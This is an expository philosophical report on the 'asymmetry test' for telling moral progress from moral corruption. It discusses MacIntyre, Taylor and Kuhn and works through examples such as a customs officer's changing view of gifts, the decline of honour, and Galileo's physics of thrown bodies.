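# Asymmetric explanatory power as a test of moral progress and moral corruption

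## The problem of judging a change of values, and the test proposed

The asymmetry test is a proposed method for deciding whether a change in a person's or society's moral values is an improvement. Under the test, a change counts as an improvement if people with the new values can explain why the old ones were mistaken and why they had seemed right, while people with the old values can give no such account of the change. The idea grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s by the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor, who were trying to show how reason can decide between outlooks that do not agree on a standard.

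*The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2018), a study of how whole societies improve morally, mentions two very large changes of this kind. People in sixteenth-century Paris burned cats as a public entertainment, which people later came to find wrong. People also once thought it wrong to lend money at interest, and later came to accept it. Most readers will call both changes improvements. The difficulty is that most readers also hold the later values.

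### Why neither set of values can judge the change

In this report, the earlier view is the values a person or society held before a change, and the later view is the values they held afterwards. Asking which view is better is a poor way to judge the change, because the answer depends on which view we judge from. Sincerely holding a value more or less means thinking it better than the alternative, so almost every change passes by the later view and fails by the earlier one. Since each verdict would be the same for almost any change, neither is evidence about whether a particular change was an improvement.

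In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel 2025), a sceptic says it is "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", meaning true by virtue of its words alone, that people who accept the mainstream morality of their time find it closer to correct than older moralities. Someone who grew up with the warrior values of Sparta or the plantation values of Virginia before the Civil War would think that we have gone wrong.

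Schwitzgebel also illustrates the problem with a model in which a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1, so that one society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. Suppose a society moves at random along one scale, from −0.3 to +0.1, back to −0.2, and on to +0.4. People at the end measure how far each stage was from their own position and get 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, which looks to them like a slow approach to the truth with one relapse. People at the start, measuring from −0.3, get 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, which looks like a decline with one brief recovery. Every step was random, and the first series ends at zero only because people at the end measured from their own position.

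Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, makes the same objection with a joke about someone who charts how much each past period differed from the present, sees the difference shrinking, and forecasts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

Both verdicts include the word "almost" because they have exceptions. A man who starts stealing while still believing that theft is wrong has changed his conduct but not his values, which condemn him. Some people think an older morality was better than their own, as the perennial complaints about the young show. People can also imagine someone wiser than themselves. Yudkowsky is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he finds it easy to picture a later civilization that counts them as people and reproaches ours. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we must regard our own values as the best possible,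 but Yudkowsky concedes that it doesn't show that past changes ran in any direction.

Some philosophers have concluded that there is no moral progress to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* cites Charles Larmore, who sees narratives of progress as instruments of "self-congratulation", and Jesse Prinz, who holds that what we call moral progress is only moral conversion. Prinz thinks values are self-affirming, so converts of every kind mistake their conversion for an advance. He allows that a change can be an improvement by non-moral standards, such as consistency, stability or well-being.

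A standard that belongs to neither side might settle the matter. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, call the set of values and principles on which judgements of progress rest an evaluative base. It may be one tradition, the overlap between several, or a theory of human rights, and the right choice depends on the audience. The moral tradition that the Dutch now share is enough to show them that their institutions have improved over a century. It would work less well for the Dutch of a century ago, who are the people with whom a change of values puts us in dispute.

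In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor (1989) describes his students raising the same obstacle. They asked for criteria, meaning considerations that both parties must acknowledge and that suffice to show one of them wrong. The argument is that in a deep enough disagreement no consideration meets both conditions, since one party rejects whatever would settle the question. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to suppose that rational argument needs such criteria.

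Historical evidence might help where argument cannot settle the question. Schwitzgebel proposes a survey of moral values across many cultures and over centuries or millennia. If cultures that start far from certain values tend to move towards them, and find them hard to leave once they get there, then moral change is not a random walk. He grants that the work would be difficult, and that something other than morality, such as capitalism, might also push history in a steady direction. Even a clean result would describe the average of many changes, so it would not show whether a particular change in one society, let alone one person, was good.

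### Progress, corruption and drift

In this report, *progress* means a change to better values. *Corruption* means a change to worse values, whether or not the person notices. *Drift* means a change whose causes have nothing to do with whether the new values are better or worse, as when someone moves to another country and gradually picks up the neighbours' attitudes.

Whether a change is progress or corruption depends on where it ends, and whether it is drift depends on what caused it, so a change can be drift and still be an improvement. Other writers use "progress" more strictly. Musschenga and Meynen require a causal link between the earlier state and the better one that follows, so they would not call it progress if an architect altered a design at random and happened to improve it.

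Buchanan and Powell distinguish moral progress from a change that is only an improvement from a moral point of view. A change is an improvement in this sense if the new state of affairs fits valid moral norms better. To count as moral progress, it must also involve people's moral capacities (their concepts, reasoning, motives and emotions). If a natural change in the environment wiped out the organisms that cause several deadly diseases, the world would be morally better, but it would be strange to call the event moral progress.

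The Roman emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended citizenship to the free men living under Roman rule, is a harder case. If he issued it to raise taxes, fill the army and quiet unrest, as some historians surmise, it was a great improvement made for nonmoral reasons. The roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide since 1450 may also have begun for nonmoral reasons, as stronger states punished killers and markets rewarded peaceful dealing. Buchanan and Powell still count the decline as a whole as moral progress, because many people now seem to have internalized the norm against killing and no longer refrain only out of fear.

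Their strictest definition of moral progress requires that people exercise or improve their moral capacities. A weaker one includes any change brought about by human motives, even self-interest, so it covers the case of Caracalla. The weakest also includes the vanished diseases, and they reject it. They don't choose between the other two because little in their book depends on the choice.

People may acquire better values by accident, or because a conqueror imposed them, and only later work out what was wrong with the old ones. The asymmetry test depends on whether the beneficiaries of a change can explain it, not on how the change came about, so it could pass a change that Buchanan and Powell would not have called moral progress when it happened.

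### The test in two conditions

A change from an earlier view to a later one counts as progress if:

1. someone who holds the later view can explain both why the earlier view was mistaken and why it seemed right to those who held it; and
2. someone who holds the earlier view cannot explain, in that view's own terms, why people moved to the later one.

Saying that a view "explains" something is shorthand for saying that its holders can use it to explain that thing. The explanation has to do more than judge the other side wrong. "They were wrong about slavery" states a disagreement and satisfies neither condition. An account of what the slaveholders failed to see, and what kept them from seeing it, is at least a candidate.

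This form of the test combines the work of two people. The requirement that the new view explain the old one's appeal comes from MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, which is about people whose beliefs collapse. One of his examples is someone who thought his employers valued him highly and suddenly loses his job. He needs a new story that shows how he could reasonably have held his old belief and how it misled him.

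The test's one-way character is clearest in Taylor, who credits it to MacIntyre. Taylor requires each of two rival views to account for the existence of the other. A move from the first to the second is a gain when people can make sense of it from the second view but cannot make sense of the reverse move from the first. Peña (2019), in the critical study *Alasdair Agonistes*, finds the same structure in MacIntyre's later defence of Thomism, the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, in which Thomists can understand and resolve the crises of their rivals, "while the converse is not the case".

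Taylor's main illustration is the replacement of Aristotle's physics by Galileo's, so extending the test to any change of values, including one person's, needs its own defence. The verdict is also comparative, so passing the test shows only that the new view is stronger than the one it replaced. In Peña's reading, MacIntyre claims that Thomism is the best view so far and leaves open that a stronger one may replace it.

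The test is attractive because it seems to escape the problem of the changed standard. Both sides already explain things, including other people's mistakes, so explanatory success is not a value held by only one of them. A follower of Prinz will object that explanatory success, like consistency, is a standard from outside morality, and that a view could explain its rivals better without being morally better. To answer this serious objection, a defender of the test has to show that success in explaining a rival's moral error is evidence about which side was in error. Whether it is depends heavily on what kind of explanation each side has.

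Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes.

| Can holders of the later view explain the earlier error and its appeal? | Can holders of the earlier view explain the change? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Progress |
| No | Yes | Corruption |
| Yes | Yes | No verdict until someone has weighed the two explanations |
| No | No | No verdict; possibly drift, or two views too far apart for either side to understand the other |

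The test for corruption reverses the test for progress. If the people who changed can say only that they no longer share their former values, while those who kept the old values can describe in detail what happened to the others, the change is suspect.

### The customs officer

An invented case shows how much the table leaves unsettled. At twenty-five, a customs officer thinks it wrong to take gifts from the importers whose goods he inspects, and he refuses them. At thirty-five he takes them. He no longer sees any harm in the gifts, so he is not acting against his own beliefs, and he says that his younger self was naive.

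He can give details to support the charge of naivety. At twenty-five he had come straight from training and knew the rulebook better than the port. He assumed that a gift buys a decision, because he had never seen importers give the same bottle to an officer who had just held up their cargo. He was also anxious to be thought honest, and being strict was the easiest way to look it. This explains why the younger man was mistaken, if he was, and why his mistake felt like integrity. The older officer could even cite Buchanan and Powell, who list among the types of moral progress "proper demoralization", in which people rightly come to see as permissible what they had thought wrong. Lending at interest is one of their examples, and he may say that gifts between people who do business are another. But a change counts as proper demoralization only if the new view is right, so he would first have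 to show that accepting the gifts is permissible.

If the younger officer were told what he would become, he would have an explanation too. The gifts were worth having, and they began small, with none much worse than the last. The senior men all took them, and a colleague who refused seemed to be criticizing the others. After he had accepted a few, he needed to believe that accepting was harmless, and so he came to believe it. This account would explain his change of mind equally well whether the gifts were harmless or ruining the service.

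Each self has some explanation of the other, so the case belongs in the table's third row. The reverse case belongs there too. An officer who takes gifts at twenty-five and refuses them at thirty-five might say that he used to be greedy and copied his colleagues, while his younger self would say that he can afford scruples now that he has been promoted. At least one of these two opposite changes is not progress, yet a test that checked only whether each side had an explanation would give the same result for both. Such explanations are easy to come up with, since almost anyone can call a former self naive or say that a changed friend was bought. To separate the two officers, the asymmetry test has to take into account how good the explanations are, and a later section puts numbers on the first officer's case for that purpose.

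Applied with that in mind, the test has six steps, in this order:

1. State both views in terms that their own holders would accept. The younger officer's rule was about trust in the service, and "he was afraid of getting into trouble" would misstate it.
2. Explain the earlier error from the later view, covering both what was wrong with the earlier view and why it had seemed right.
3. Ask what a holder of the earlier view would say about the change, and give that answer its best form.
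4. Allow for experience that only one side has had. The older officer has spent ten years at the port, and the younger man can only guess what those years would teach him or do to him.
5. Weigh the two explanations against each other and against the facts of the case.
6. Check for the known ways in which the test fails. A corrupt view may supply its holders with a ready story about everyone who rejects it, and people with a better view may not yet be able to say what was wrong with the old one.

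## Stating both views fairly, and whether they can be compared

The first step in the test is to state the earlier and later views, each in words its own holders would accept. This is hard because the person applying the test usually holds one of the views and knows the other mainly as a mistake that people gave up.

A fair statement of a view includes the problems its holders saw in it, since later steps ask what each side could explain by its own standards. A duellist would have said that a gentleman whose word was publicly doubted must show that he would risk his life for it, though a modern reader might say that duellists thought killing was an acceptable way to end an argument. Duellists would also have known of a serious religious objection. As Appiah (2023) recounts, the church had condemned trial by combat as early as the ninth century, and in 1563 the Council of Trent condemned the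 "detestable custom of dueling". In 1797 the Protestant campaigner William Wilberforce wrote that the duel's essential guilt lay in preferring the favour of men to the favour of God. Most European gentlemen belonged to a church, so a man who fought was going against something he professed to believe. Leaving this out makes the duellist seem more comfortable than he probably was, and omits one of the few criticisms he would have had to take seriously.

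### Separating values from facts and circumstances

People may start to act differently, without changing their values, because they have learned something or because their situation has changed. Either may be true of the customs officer. His years at the port have persuaded him that gifts don't buy decisions. If his younger self cared only that no importer should get special treatment, he has kept that value and changed his mind about what gifts do. His situation would have changed if the service now made officers log every gift and put it into a common fund. Accepting a gift would then be a different act from the one he refused when he was younger.

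To find out whether a value has changed, the judge can ask whether the younger man would still refuse presents if he believed what the older man believes and worked under the same rules. If he would, on the grounds that an officer who takes presents gives importers a reason to doubt him whatever he decides, then the value has changed and the test applies.

Facts and values don't always separate this cleanly. The older officer now has a motive for believing that gifts are harmless, so the judge should record both the belief and how he came to hold it. A factual mistake can also help explain a moral one, which matters at the next step.

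### Learning a view from the inside

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that someone who wants to judge between two moral traditions has to learn the rival's language as a "second first language". Adults usually learn a foreign language by matching its words to words of their own, but MacIntyre wants them to learn the rival tradition as children learn a language, by joining in with what the people around them do. Children who learn this way come to know how to use a word in situations nobody has explained. The adult should likewise understand the rival tradition well enough to argue within it and apply it to new cases.

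People who have two first languages can tell where translation fails. One of MacIntyre's examples is the Irish city called both "Doire Columcille" and "Londonderry". The first name refers to the oak grove of Saint Columba, while the second dates from the seventeenth century, when London companies financed an English settlement there. Both names refer to the same place, but a speaker who swaps one for the other says something different about whose city it is. A judge who knew only the English name wouldn't know that the translation had left anything out.

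Few judges will know Sparta this well, so the demand is better treated as something to work toward than as a minimum requirement. An easier check is to show the statement of a view to someone who still holds it. If nobody does, the judge can consider whether the statement would have held up in the arguments that the view's holders had with each other.

A judge who caricatures one view will wrongly favor the other. Suppose she writes down the younger officer's view as "gifts are against the rules". She can then easily explain why he was mistaken (he confused rules with ethics) and why the mistake appealed to him (rules are comforting), while someone who held so simple a view could say little about why anybody abandoned it. Both conditions of the test seem to hold, so the older officer's change counts as progress, but she has only refuted a view that nobody held. Caricaturing the later view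 has the opposite effect and makes a sound change look like corruption.

People also misstate old views by reading them too charitably. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) discusses the common claim that Newton's physics is a special case of Einstein's, correct for bodies that move slowly. Physicists can derive equations that look like Newton's from Einstein's. But Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy, so the derived equations are Newton's only if we change what he meant. Kuhn adds that the same method would protect any theory from criticism, since we could always restrict it to the cases where it worked. Someone who says that honour was "really" an early form of self-respect misstates a moral view in this way. This reading leaves the later view nothing to correct, and it omits what duellists cared about, their standing among their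 equals.

### Kuhn's challenge

Even a judge who knows both views from the inside may find no standard for comparing them. Kuhn's argument for this is the best known, and it concerns science, where one would least expect the problem.

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is a scientific achievement that everyone in a field recognizes and that for a time gives its members model problems and solutions. Most research is what he calls normal science, which uses those models to solve further puzzles. An anomaly is a fact that scientists should be able to explain by the paradigm's own standards but cannot. One anomaly rarely changes anything, because every theory leaves some puzzles unsolved, and scientists who rejected theories for failing to fit some facts would have to reject every theory. But when the best people in a field repeatedly fail to resolve an anomaly, the field may enter a crisis, in which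 scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start to propose rivals. Outside pressure can help cause a crisis, as the need for a better calendar did in the time of Copernicus.

Scientists then have to choose between paradigms, and their usual ways of settling a question depend on the paradigm in dispute. "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence", Kuhn writes. He thinks these circular arguments can be very persuasive, because they show what scientific work would be like under the new paradigm, but they can't compel anyone who refuses to step into the circle. He compares this to a political revolution, in which the parties recognize no institution above them both.

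Kuhn calls rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure, and he gives three reasons.

Supporters of competing paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Aristotle and Descartes had offered causes for the attraction between bodies, and Newton offered none, so many of his contemporaries rejected his theory. As physicists found that they couldn't do without it, they came to accept gravity as a basic property of matter and stopped asking for its cause. In Kuhn's view, the standards of physics changed to suit the new paradigm, without rising or falling. This makes it hard to credit Newton with meeting the standards of good physics, since his success had altered them.

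Supporters of rival paradigms also use the same words with different meanings. Before Copernicus, "earth" partly meant something that stays in place, so the claim that the earth moved sounded mad. Laymen who laughed at Einstein's curved space used "space" to mean something flat by definition. Kuhn says neither group was simply mistaken, because each change of theory partly changed what the words meant.

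Kuhn thinks the most fundamental difference between the two sides is in what they see. When a weight swings on a string, a follower of Aristotle sees a body slowly falling while something holds it back. A physicist after Galileo sees a pendulum repeating the same motion. Kuhn admits that he can't fully explain the sense in which the two work in "different worlds", but he insists that both are looking at the same thing and can't see whatever they please. He concludes that people move from one paradigm to the other through something like a conversion, not a step at a time, and that some never do. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and the chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory.

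The two officers at the port differ in all three ways. The younger officer asks whether importers can trust the service, while the older one asks whether a gift has ever changed a decision. Only the younger officer's idea of a gift includes the suspicion of a bribe. When someone leaves a bottle on the desk, he sees an attempt to buy him, and the older officer sees good manners.

If this were all, the asymmetry test could never show whether a deep change was progress or corruption. Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from it, both of which MacIntyre rejects. Relativists infer that nobody can have a compelling reason to prefer one tradition's claims to another's, since standards of reasoning apply only inside a tradition. Perspectivists also give up the idea that either tradition could be true,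 and treat the two as complementary ways of seeing the world.

Kuhn's own claims support less than this. He writes that communication between the two sides is partial, and that they are always "at least slightly at cross-purposes", which leaves room for a good deal of understanding. In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson objected that Kuhn himself describes the old sciences very well in modern terms. This is a strong objection to the claim that the two sides can't understand each other at all. It is weaker against the claim that they lack a shared standard, because someone can understand a view perfectly and still have no neutral way to grade it. MacIntyre and Taylor each reply that even without such a standard, it may be possible to assess the change from one view to the other rationally. Their replies belong to the next two steps of the test.

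### What people lose when a better theory wins

Kuhn also noticed that scientists who adopt a better theory may lose the ability to explain things they could explain before. His best example is phlogiston, a substance that most eighteenth-century chemists thought was present in everything that burns. According to Kuhn, phlogiston let them explain why some bodies burn, why the volume of air shrinks when something burns in a closed space, and why metals are so much more alike than their ores. On this theory, a metal was an ore combined with phlogiston, and metals were alike because they all contained phlogiston.

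Antoine Lavoisier replaced the phlogiston theory with a theory of combustion based on oxygen. His followers could account for changes of weight in chemical reactions, which phlogiston chemists had scarcely tried to do. But they could no longer explain why metals were alike, and they stopped asking. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists didn't count it against a theory that it left the qualities of compounds unexplained. The question was a good one, though, and in the twentieth century chemists took it up again and found answers.

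Philosophers still disagree about why chemists changed their minds. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that no theory of scientific method has explained the usual story, in which phlogiston was dominant in 1772 and the vast majority of chemists had abandoned it by 1789. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, an early proposal of Lavoisier's met a cool reception, and he avoided open confrontation for the next six years. He attacked phlogiston openly only after the discovery of the composition of water in 1783 let him complete a reasonably full theory. A judge comparing the two sides in 1780 would have seen a much weaker version of Lavoisier's view, so a statement of either view needs a date.

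The decline of honour is a moral parallel. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes the sociologist Peter Berger's essay "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor", which contrasts honour, "a direct expression of status, a source of solidarity among social equals", with dignity, which belongs to a human being stripped of every social role. Berger adds that honour also sets people apart from their inferiors. Thinking in terms of dignity is a great gain because it lets people say that a servant has the same worth as a duke, which followers of honour found much harder to say.

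Still, we lost something when we gave up honour. Suppose a man's colleagues mock him in public, and he loses no money and keeps his job. In the language of honour he has been injured, because his standing among his equals has fallen. The language of dignity treats his worth as unchanged, so we say his feelings are hurt. We may still think the colleagues behaved badly, but it has become harder to say what they took from him.

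A columnist in The Spectator (1958) regretted that honour had disappeared as a watchword because "it stands for something good", and he linked it to his countrymen's contempt for informers. He also claimed that honour was "not understood at all" in Russia and China, which is a caricature of the kind described above. A *Book Review* of *Why Honor Matters* quotes a present-day defence by the book's author, the philosopher Tamler Sommers. Sommers accepts liberal values such as toleration, but he finds courage, solidarity and hospitality in honour, and he prefers it to dignity because honour exists only when other people recognize it. The loss of the older language can therefore be felt by someone who shares the later values, which is some evidence that the loss is real.

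Berger's account also shows why the judge needs to note circumstances separately. According to *The Slighting of Dignity* (2018), Berger attributes the change to modern technology and economic growth, along with greater social mobility and communication. People in pre-industrial societies found their identity in lasting roles. Once people change jobs, towns and classes, a sense of worth that depends on one's place is harder to sustain. On this explanation, honour became unworkable, but that doesn't show it was wrong. To the extent that Berger is right about the causes, the change was drift, though it may well have been an improvement too. He also points out that people recognized a humanity beneath social roles long before the modern period, in the Hebrew Bible and in Greek tragedy, so a fair statement of the earlier view wouldn't imply that its holders had no idea of dignity.

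### Kuhn's five values, and what carries over to morals

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, answered critics who accused him of turning the choice between theories into "a matter of mob psychology" by listing five standards that scientists share. A good theory is accurate, meaning its results agree with experiment and observation. It is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, applying well beyond the facts that prompted it. It is simple, bringing order to things that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or relationships.

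These standards guide the choice without dictating it, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Kuhn's example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, where a reasonable astronomer could have chosen either. Accuracy didn't decide it, since Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day, including the explanation of why stones fall, required a stationary earth. Simplicity depended on what one counted. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

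Others think the difficulty is worse than Kuhn allowed. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, based on a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no rule for combining several rankings of the options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Okasha argues that if accuracy, simplicity and the other standards each rank the competing theories, as voters rank candidates, then no acceptable rule can combine those rankings into a verdict. The paper answers him by appealing to the subjective elements in Kuhn's account, which leaves scientists room to interpret and weigh the standards differently.

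Kuhn has a further reply in the case of science: scientists care above all about solving puzzles, and later theories solve them better than earlier ones, so he calls himself "a convinced believer in scientific progress". This progress is limited, because in his 1970 postscript, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes, he denied that it makes sense to call theories more or less close to the truth. He doesn't extend this reply to morals. He compares supporters of rival theories to members of different cultures and concedes that his position, "applied to culture and its development", is relativistic. He thinks science escapes relativism because its members give priority to puzzle-solving, and a society has no such agreed priority.

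The five values carry over unevenly. Consistency carries over best, since almost everyone is embarrassed to find that they have applied a principle to others and not to themselves. Scope is disputed. Believers in equal dignity think it a merit that the idea covers everybody, but honour separated equals from inferiors, and many who held to it would have thought a code covering everybody worthless. Simplicity is disputed too, since Sommers objects to liberal ethics because it is too systematic and abstract for a messy world. Accuracy is the hardest to carry over. Chemists on both sides could weigh the same residue, but people with different values may react differently to the same case, and each side will treat its own reaction as the observation to be explained. As for fruitfulness, people with new values often notice wrongs that nobody had named, but their opponents will say that they invented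 those wrongs.

The judge therefore can't score two moral views on an agreed list. This is a more serious problem for grading whole moralities than for the asymmetry test, which requires only that each side explain how the other came to think as it did. Both sides accept many ordinary facts about motives, incentives and who knew what. The test depends on those shared facts and on some agreement about what makes an explanation good. If the two sides lack even that, the case goes in the bottom row of the table of outcomes, with no verdict.

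### What the judge should write down

The notes from this step should be specific enough that someone who holds either view could correct them. For the two cases in this section, they might begin as follows.

| What to record | From honour to dignity | The customs officer |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier view, as its holders would put it | A gentleman must defend his name among his equals, at the risk of his life if need be | An officer who takes presents gives importers a reason to doubt him, whatever he decides |
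| The later view, as its holders would put it | Everyone has a worth that no rank confers and no insult removes | A present between people who work together is a courtesy, and a fair officer stays fair |
| Problems that holders admit | Duelling broke a Christian's duty to God (earlier view); it is hard to say what an insult takes from its victim (later view) | He couldn't say whether a cup of coffee counted (earlier view); he can't say how large a present would be too large (later view) |
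| New facts and circumstances | More mobility and communication; roles that no longer last a lifetime | Ten years at the port; a belief that gifts don't change decisions |
| Words whose meaning has moved | "Honour", "insult" | "Gift", "fair" |
| What holders of the later view can no longer say | That a man has suffered an injury when he has lost only his standing | That an officer did wrong by accepting a bottle that changed no decision |

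People tend to leave out the last row because those who hold the later view have usually stopped asking the questions that belong there. The older officer thinks an officer who decided fairly has nothing to explain, so he doesn't feel that he has lost an answer. Similarly, a nineteenth-century chemist felt no need to say why metals were alike.

An entry in that row doesn't by itself count against the later view. People who stopped believing in witches lost a ready explanation for failed harvests and were better off without it. For each loss, the judge should ask whether the old question was worth asking and look for signs that people still need an answer to it. For example, an importer who wonders whether his cargo is at the back of the queue because he has never sent a bottle is still asking the younger officer's question.

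## Explaining why the earlier view went wrong and why it seemed right

After stating both views fairly, the judge asks whether someone who holds the later view can explain both what was wrong with the earlier one and why sensible people believed it. In his 1977 essay, MacIntyre shows why neither explanation is enough alone.

### The dismissed employee

MacIntyre uses the term *epistemological crisis* for the point at which a person or tradition can no longer solve its problems by its own standards. His first examples come from ordinary life, including a man who loses his job, someone whose supposed friends vote to keep him out of their club, and someone who falls out of love and wonders how he could have misjudged the other person so badly. Each discovers that what he took for clear evidence fits a rival interpretation just as well.

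Suppose the employee's manager praised his reports and let him work unsupervised, and he took both as signs that she valued him. After the dismissal he learns that she praised everybody's reports and left him alone because she had already decided not to keep him. Both things happened, but he now interprets them differently. He can explain why he thought she valued him, since praise and independence usually do mean that, and why they misled him, since in that office they didn't.

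If the man had said only "I was a fool", he would have admitted the mistake without making sense of why he held the old belief, and he would have no way to tell which of his present beliefs are equally foolish. Saying "anyone would have thought the same" would make the old belief reasonable, but he still wouldn't know what went wrong and might make the same mistake with his next employer. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains that MacIntyre asks for more than a corrected belief because the crisis has also damaged the man's trust in his own judgement, which he can rebuild only with an account of how that judgement failed.

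### Hamlet and Emma

MacIntyre's main example is Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his uncle married to his mother. Payne (2021) recounts in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narratives, And Apologetics* that Hamlet can read these events as a revenge story from the Norse sagas, as the affairs of a Renaissance court, or as a Machiavellian struggle for power. He also has to decide whether to believe his mother, his old friends or his father's ghost. He can't choose a reading until he knows what counts as evidence, but that depends on which reading he adopts.

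Hamlet partly resolves his doubt about the ghost by having actors perform a murder like the one it described and watching the king's face. If the ghost lied, the king has no reason to be troubled. Hamlet still has to interpret the king's reaction, but it should differ depending on whether the ghost told the truth. Someone judging a change of values can likewise look for an observation that should differ between the rival explanations of that change.

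Payne sets this beside MacIntyre's criticism of Descartes, who tried to doubt everything at once. MacIntyre objects that someone who really believed he knew nothing wouldn't know how to begin doubting, because he would have no idea what would settle a doubt. Descartes kept his language and his training throughout, and the historian Étienne Gilson showed that many of Descartes's supposedly spontaneous reflections repeated sentences from his school textbooks. A real crisis is therefore always partial, and people get out of it by using beliefs and skills they haven't questioned.

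The same argument counts against the strongest reading of Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms are incommensurable. If scientists in a crisis had to give up every standard at once, they could move to a new theory only by something like conversion. But they still have much to work with, including old observations and a record of the problems their predecessors failed to solve, and a new theory has to account for these. MacIntyre accepts that scientists keep rewriting the story of their subject, but he denies that this makes progress an illusion, since the stories can become more adequate to the phenomena. He holds that a successful scientific theory has to let people see why they must reject or modify earlier theories and why those theories "could have remained credible" before it came along.

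MacIntyre doesn't claim that the new story is final. In a passage quoted in *More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006), he allows people to claim only that nobody has yet given a better account than theirs. He adds that the standards for judging accounts will themselves change, in ways nobody can foresee. He contrasts Hamlet, who learns this, with the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma misjudges her friend Harriet's social position, discovers her error and adopts Mr Knightley's opinion, but nothing in the novel suggests that anyone might one day correct Mr Knightley. MacIntyre thinks most philosophers have, like Emma, treated their new view as final.

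If our standards for a good account also change, a critic could object that people with the later view may be judging their own account by standards they acquired along with it, which is the problem the asymmetry test was meant to solve. MacIntyre's reply to Kuhn answers only part of this objection. The new account still has to fit the facts that supported the old one, and those facts don't depend on the new standards. But the requirement to explain why the earlier view seemed right is also a standard, and by his own argument people may one day revise it. Anyone applying the test should therefore treat a verdict of progress as the best one available at the time.

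### Galileo and the thrown stone

The history of theories of projectile motion contains a very good explanation of an error. In Aristotle's physics, heavy bodies move naturally towards the centre of the world, and any other motion needs a mover in contact with the moving body. A cart fits this theory, since it moves while the ox pulls it and stops soon after the ox stops. A thrown stone is an anomaly, because it keeps going after it leaves the hand, with nothing obvious pushing it.

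Aristotle thought that air keeps a thrown stone moving. The thrower sets the air moving and gives it the power to push, each layer of air passes this power to the next, and the stone falls when the power runs out. In the sixth century the philosopher John Philoponus pointed out that if this were true, an army could launch stones by beating the air behind them. He proposed that the thrower puts a force into the stone. In the fourteenth century the Paris philosopher Jean Buridan called this force *impetus* and gave more evidence against Aristotle's explanation. A smith's wheel keeps spinning although it never leaves its place, so no air can be rushing in behind it. A lance with a sharp point at each end flies as well as one with a blunt end, although air could hardly push on a point. Sailors on a boat still gliding upstream after the haulers let go feel wind in their faces and none at their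 backs.

Buridan thought impetus grew with a body's speed and quantity of matter, and lasted until something resisted it. Others, including the young Galileo, thought it died away by itself. Galileo compared the force in a thrown body to the heat in iron taken out of a fire. All these thinkers were trying to find what keeps a thrown stone moving.

Once physicists accepted the principle of inertia, they stopped looking for what keeps a thrown stone moving. A body keeps its speed and direction unless something acts on it, so they have to explain only why the stone slows down or turns. In 1638 Galileo used a version of this idea to work out the path of a projectile. If we ignore air resistance, a ball thrown horizontally at speed *v* travels a distance *x* = *vt* in time *t*. In the same time it falls *y* = ½*gt*², as a dropped ball would, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Eliminating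 *t* gives *y* = *gx*²/(2*v*²), which is a parabola. At 10 metres per second, the ball has fallen about 5 metres when it is 10 metres away, and about 20 metres when it is 20 metres away. Galileo didn't have the general principle in its later form. Damerow, Freudenthal and colleagues note in *Proofs and Paradoxes* that Newton and others completed the classical theory, so a fair comparison with Aristotle should use their version.

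Physicists with this theory can also explain why the older ones seemed right. On the ground, friction slows almost everything that moves. If friction pulls back on the cart with a force of 200 newtons, the ox has to pull with 200 newtons to keep it at a steady speed, and the cart soon stops when the ox does. Anyone who doesn't count friction as a force will conclude from everyday experience that things keep moving only while something pushes or pulls them.

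The new theory also explains the repairs to the old one. Aristotle's idea that air keeps a thrown stone moving failed because air resists the stone far more than it helps. Buridan's repair did much better because impetus, which grows with matter and speed, is close to what physicists now call momentum, although he treated it as the cause of the motion. Those who thought impetus faded by itself had noticed that thrown things slow down, but they attributed the slowing to the stone rather than the air. The new theory therefore explains the thrown stone, the Aristotelians' confidence, the order in which they tried their repairs, and why some repairs worked better than others, and few theories of moral error explain nearly as much.

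### Three conditions for ending a crisis

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, MacIntyre turned the idea into conditions that a person or a tradition must meet to end a crisis. Lutz summarizes them, and in slightly plainer words they are:

1. People find a solution to the problems that caused the crisis.
2. They explain why their earlier view had been open to that kind of failure.
3. They show how the solution and the explanation fit into the longer history of their tradition.

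A duellist who also believes, as his church teaches, that duelling is a sin has a crisis of the right kind, because both beliefs are his own. Suppose he comes to think that his worth doesn't depend on what other gentlemen say of him. An insult then no longer obliges him to fight, so his beliefs no longer conflict. He can also explain why the old belief was so hard to question. A man who refused a challenge could lose his friends, his career or his marriage, so a loss of standing felt like a loss of worth, and everyone he might have asked for advice stood to lose the same things. His solution also fits his tradition, since his church had long taught that God does not measure people by rank.

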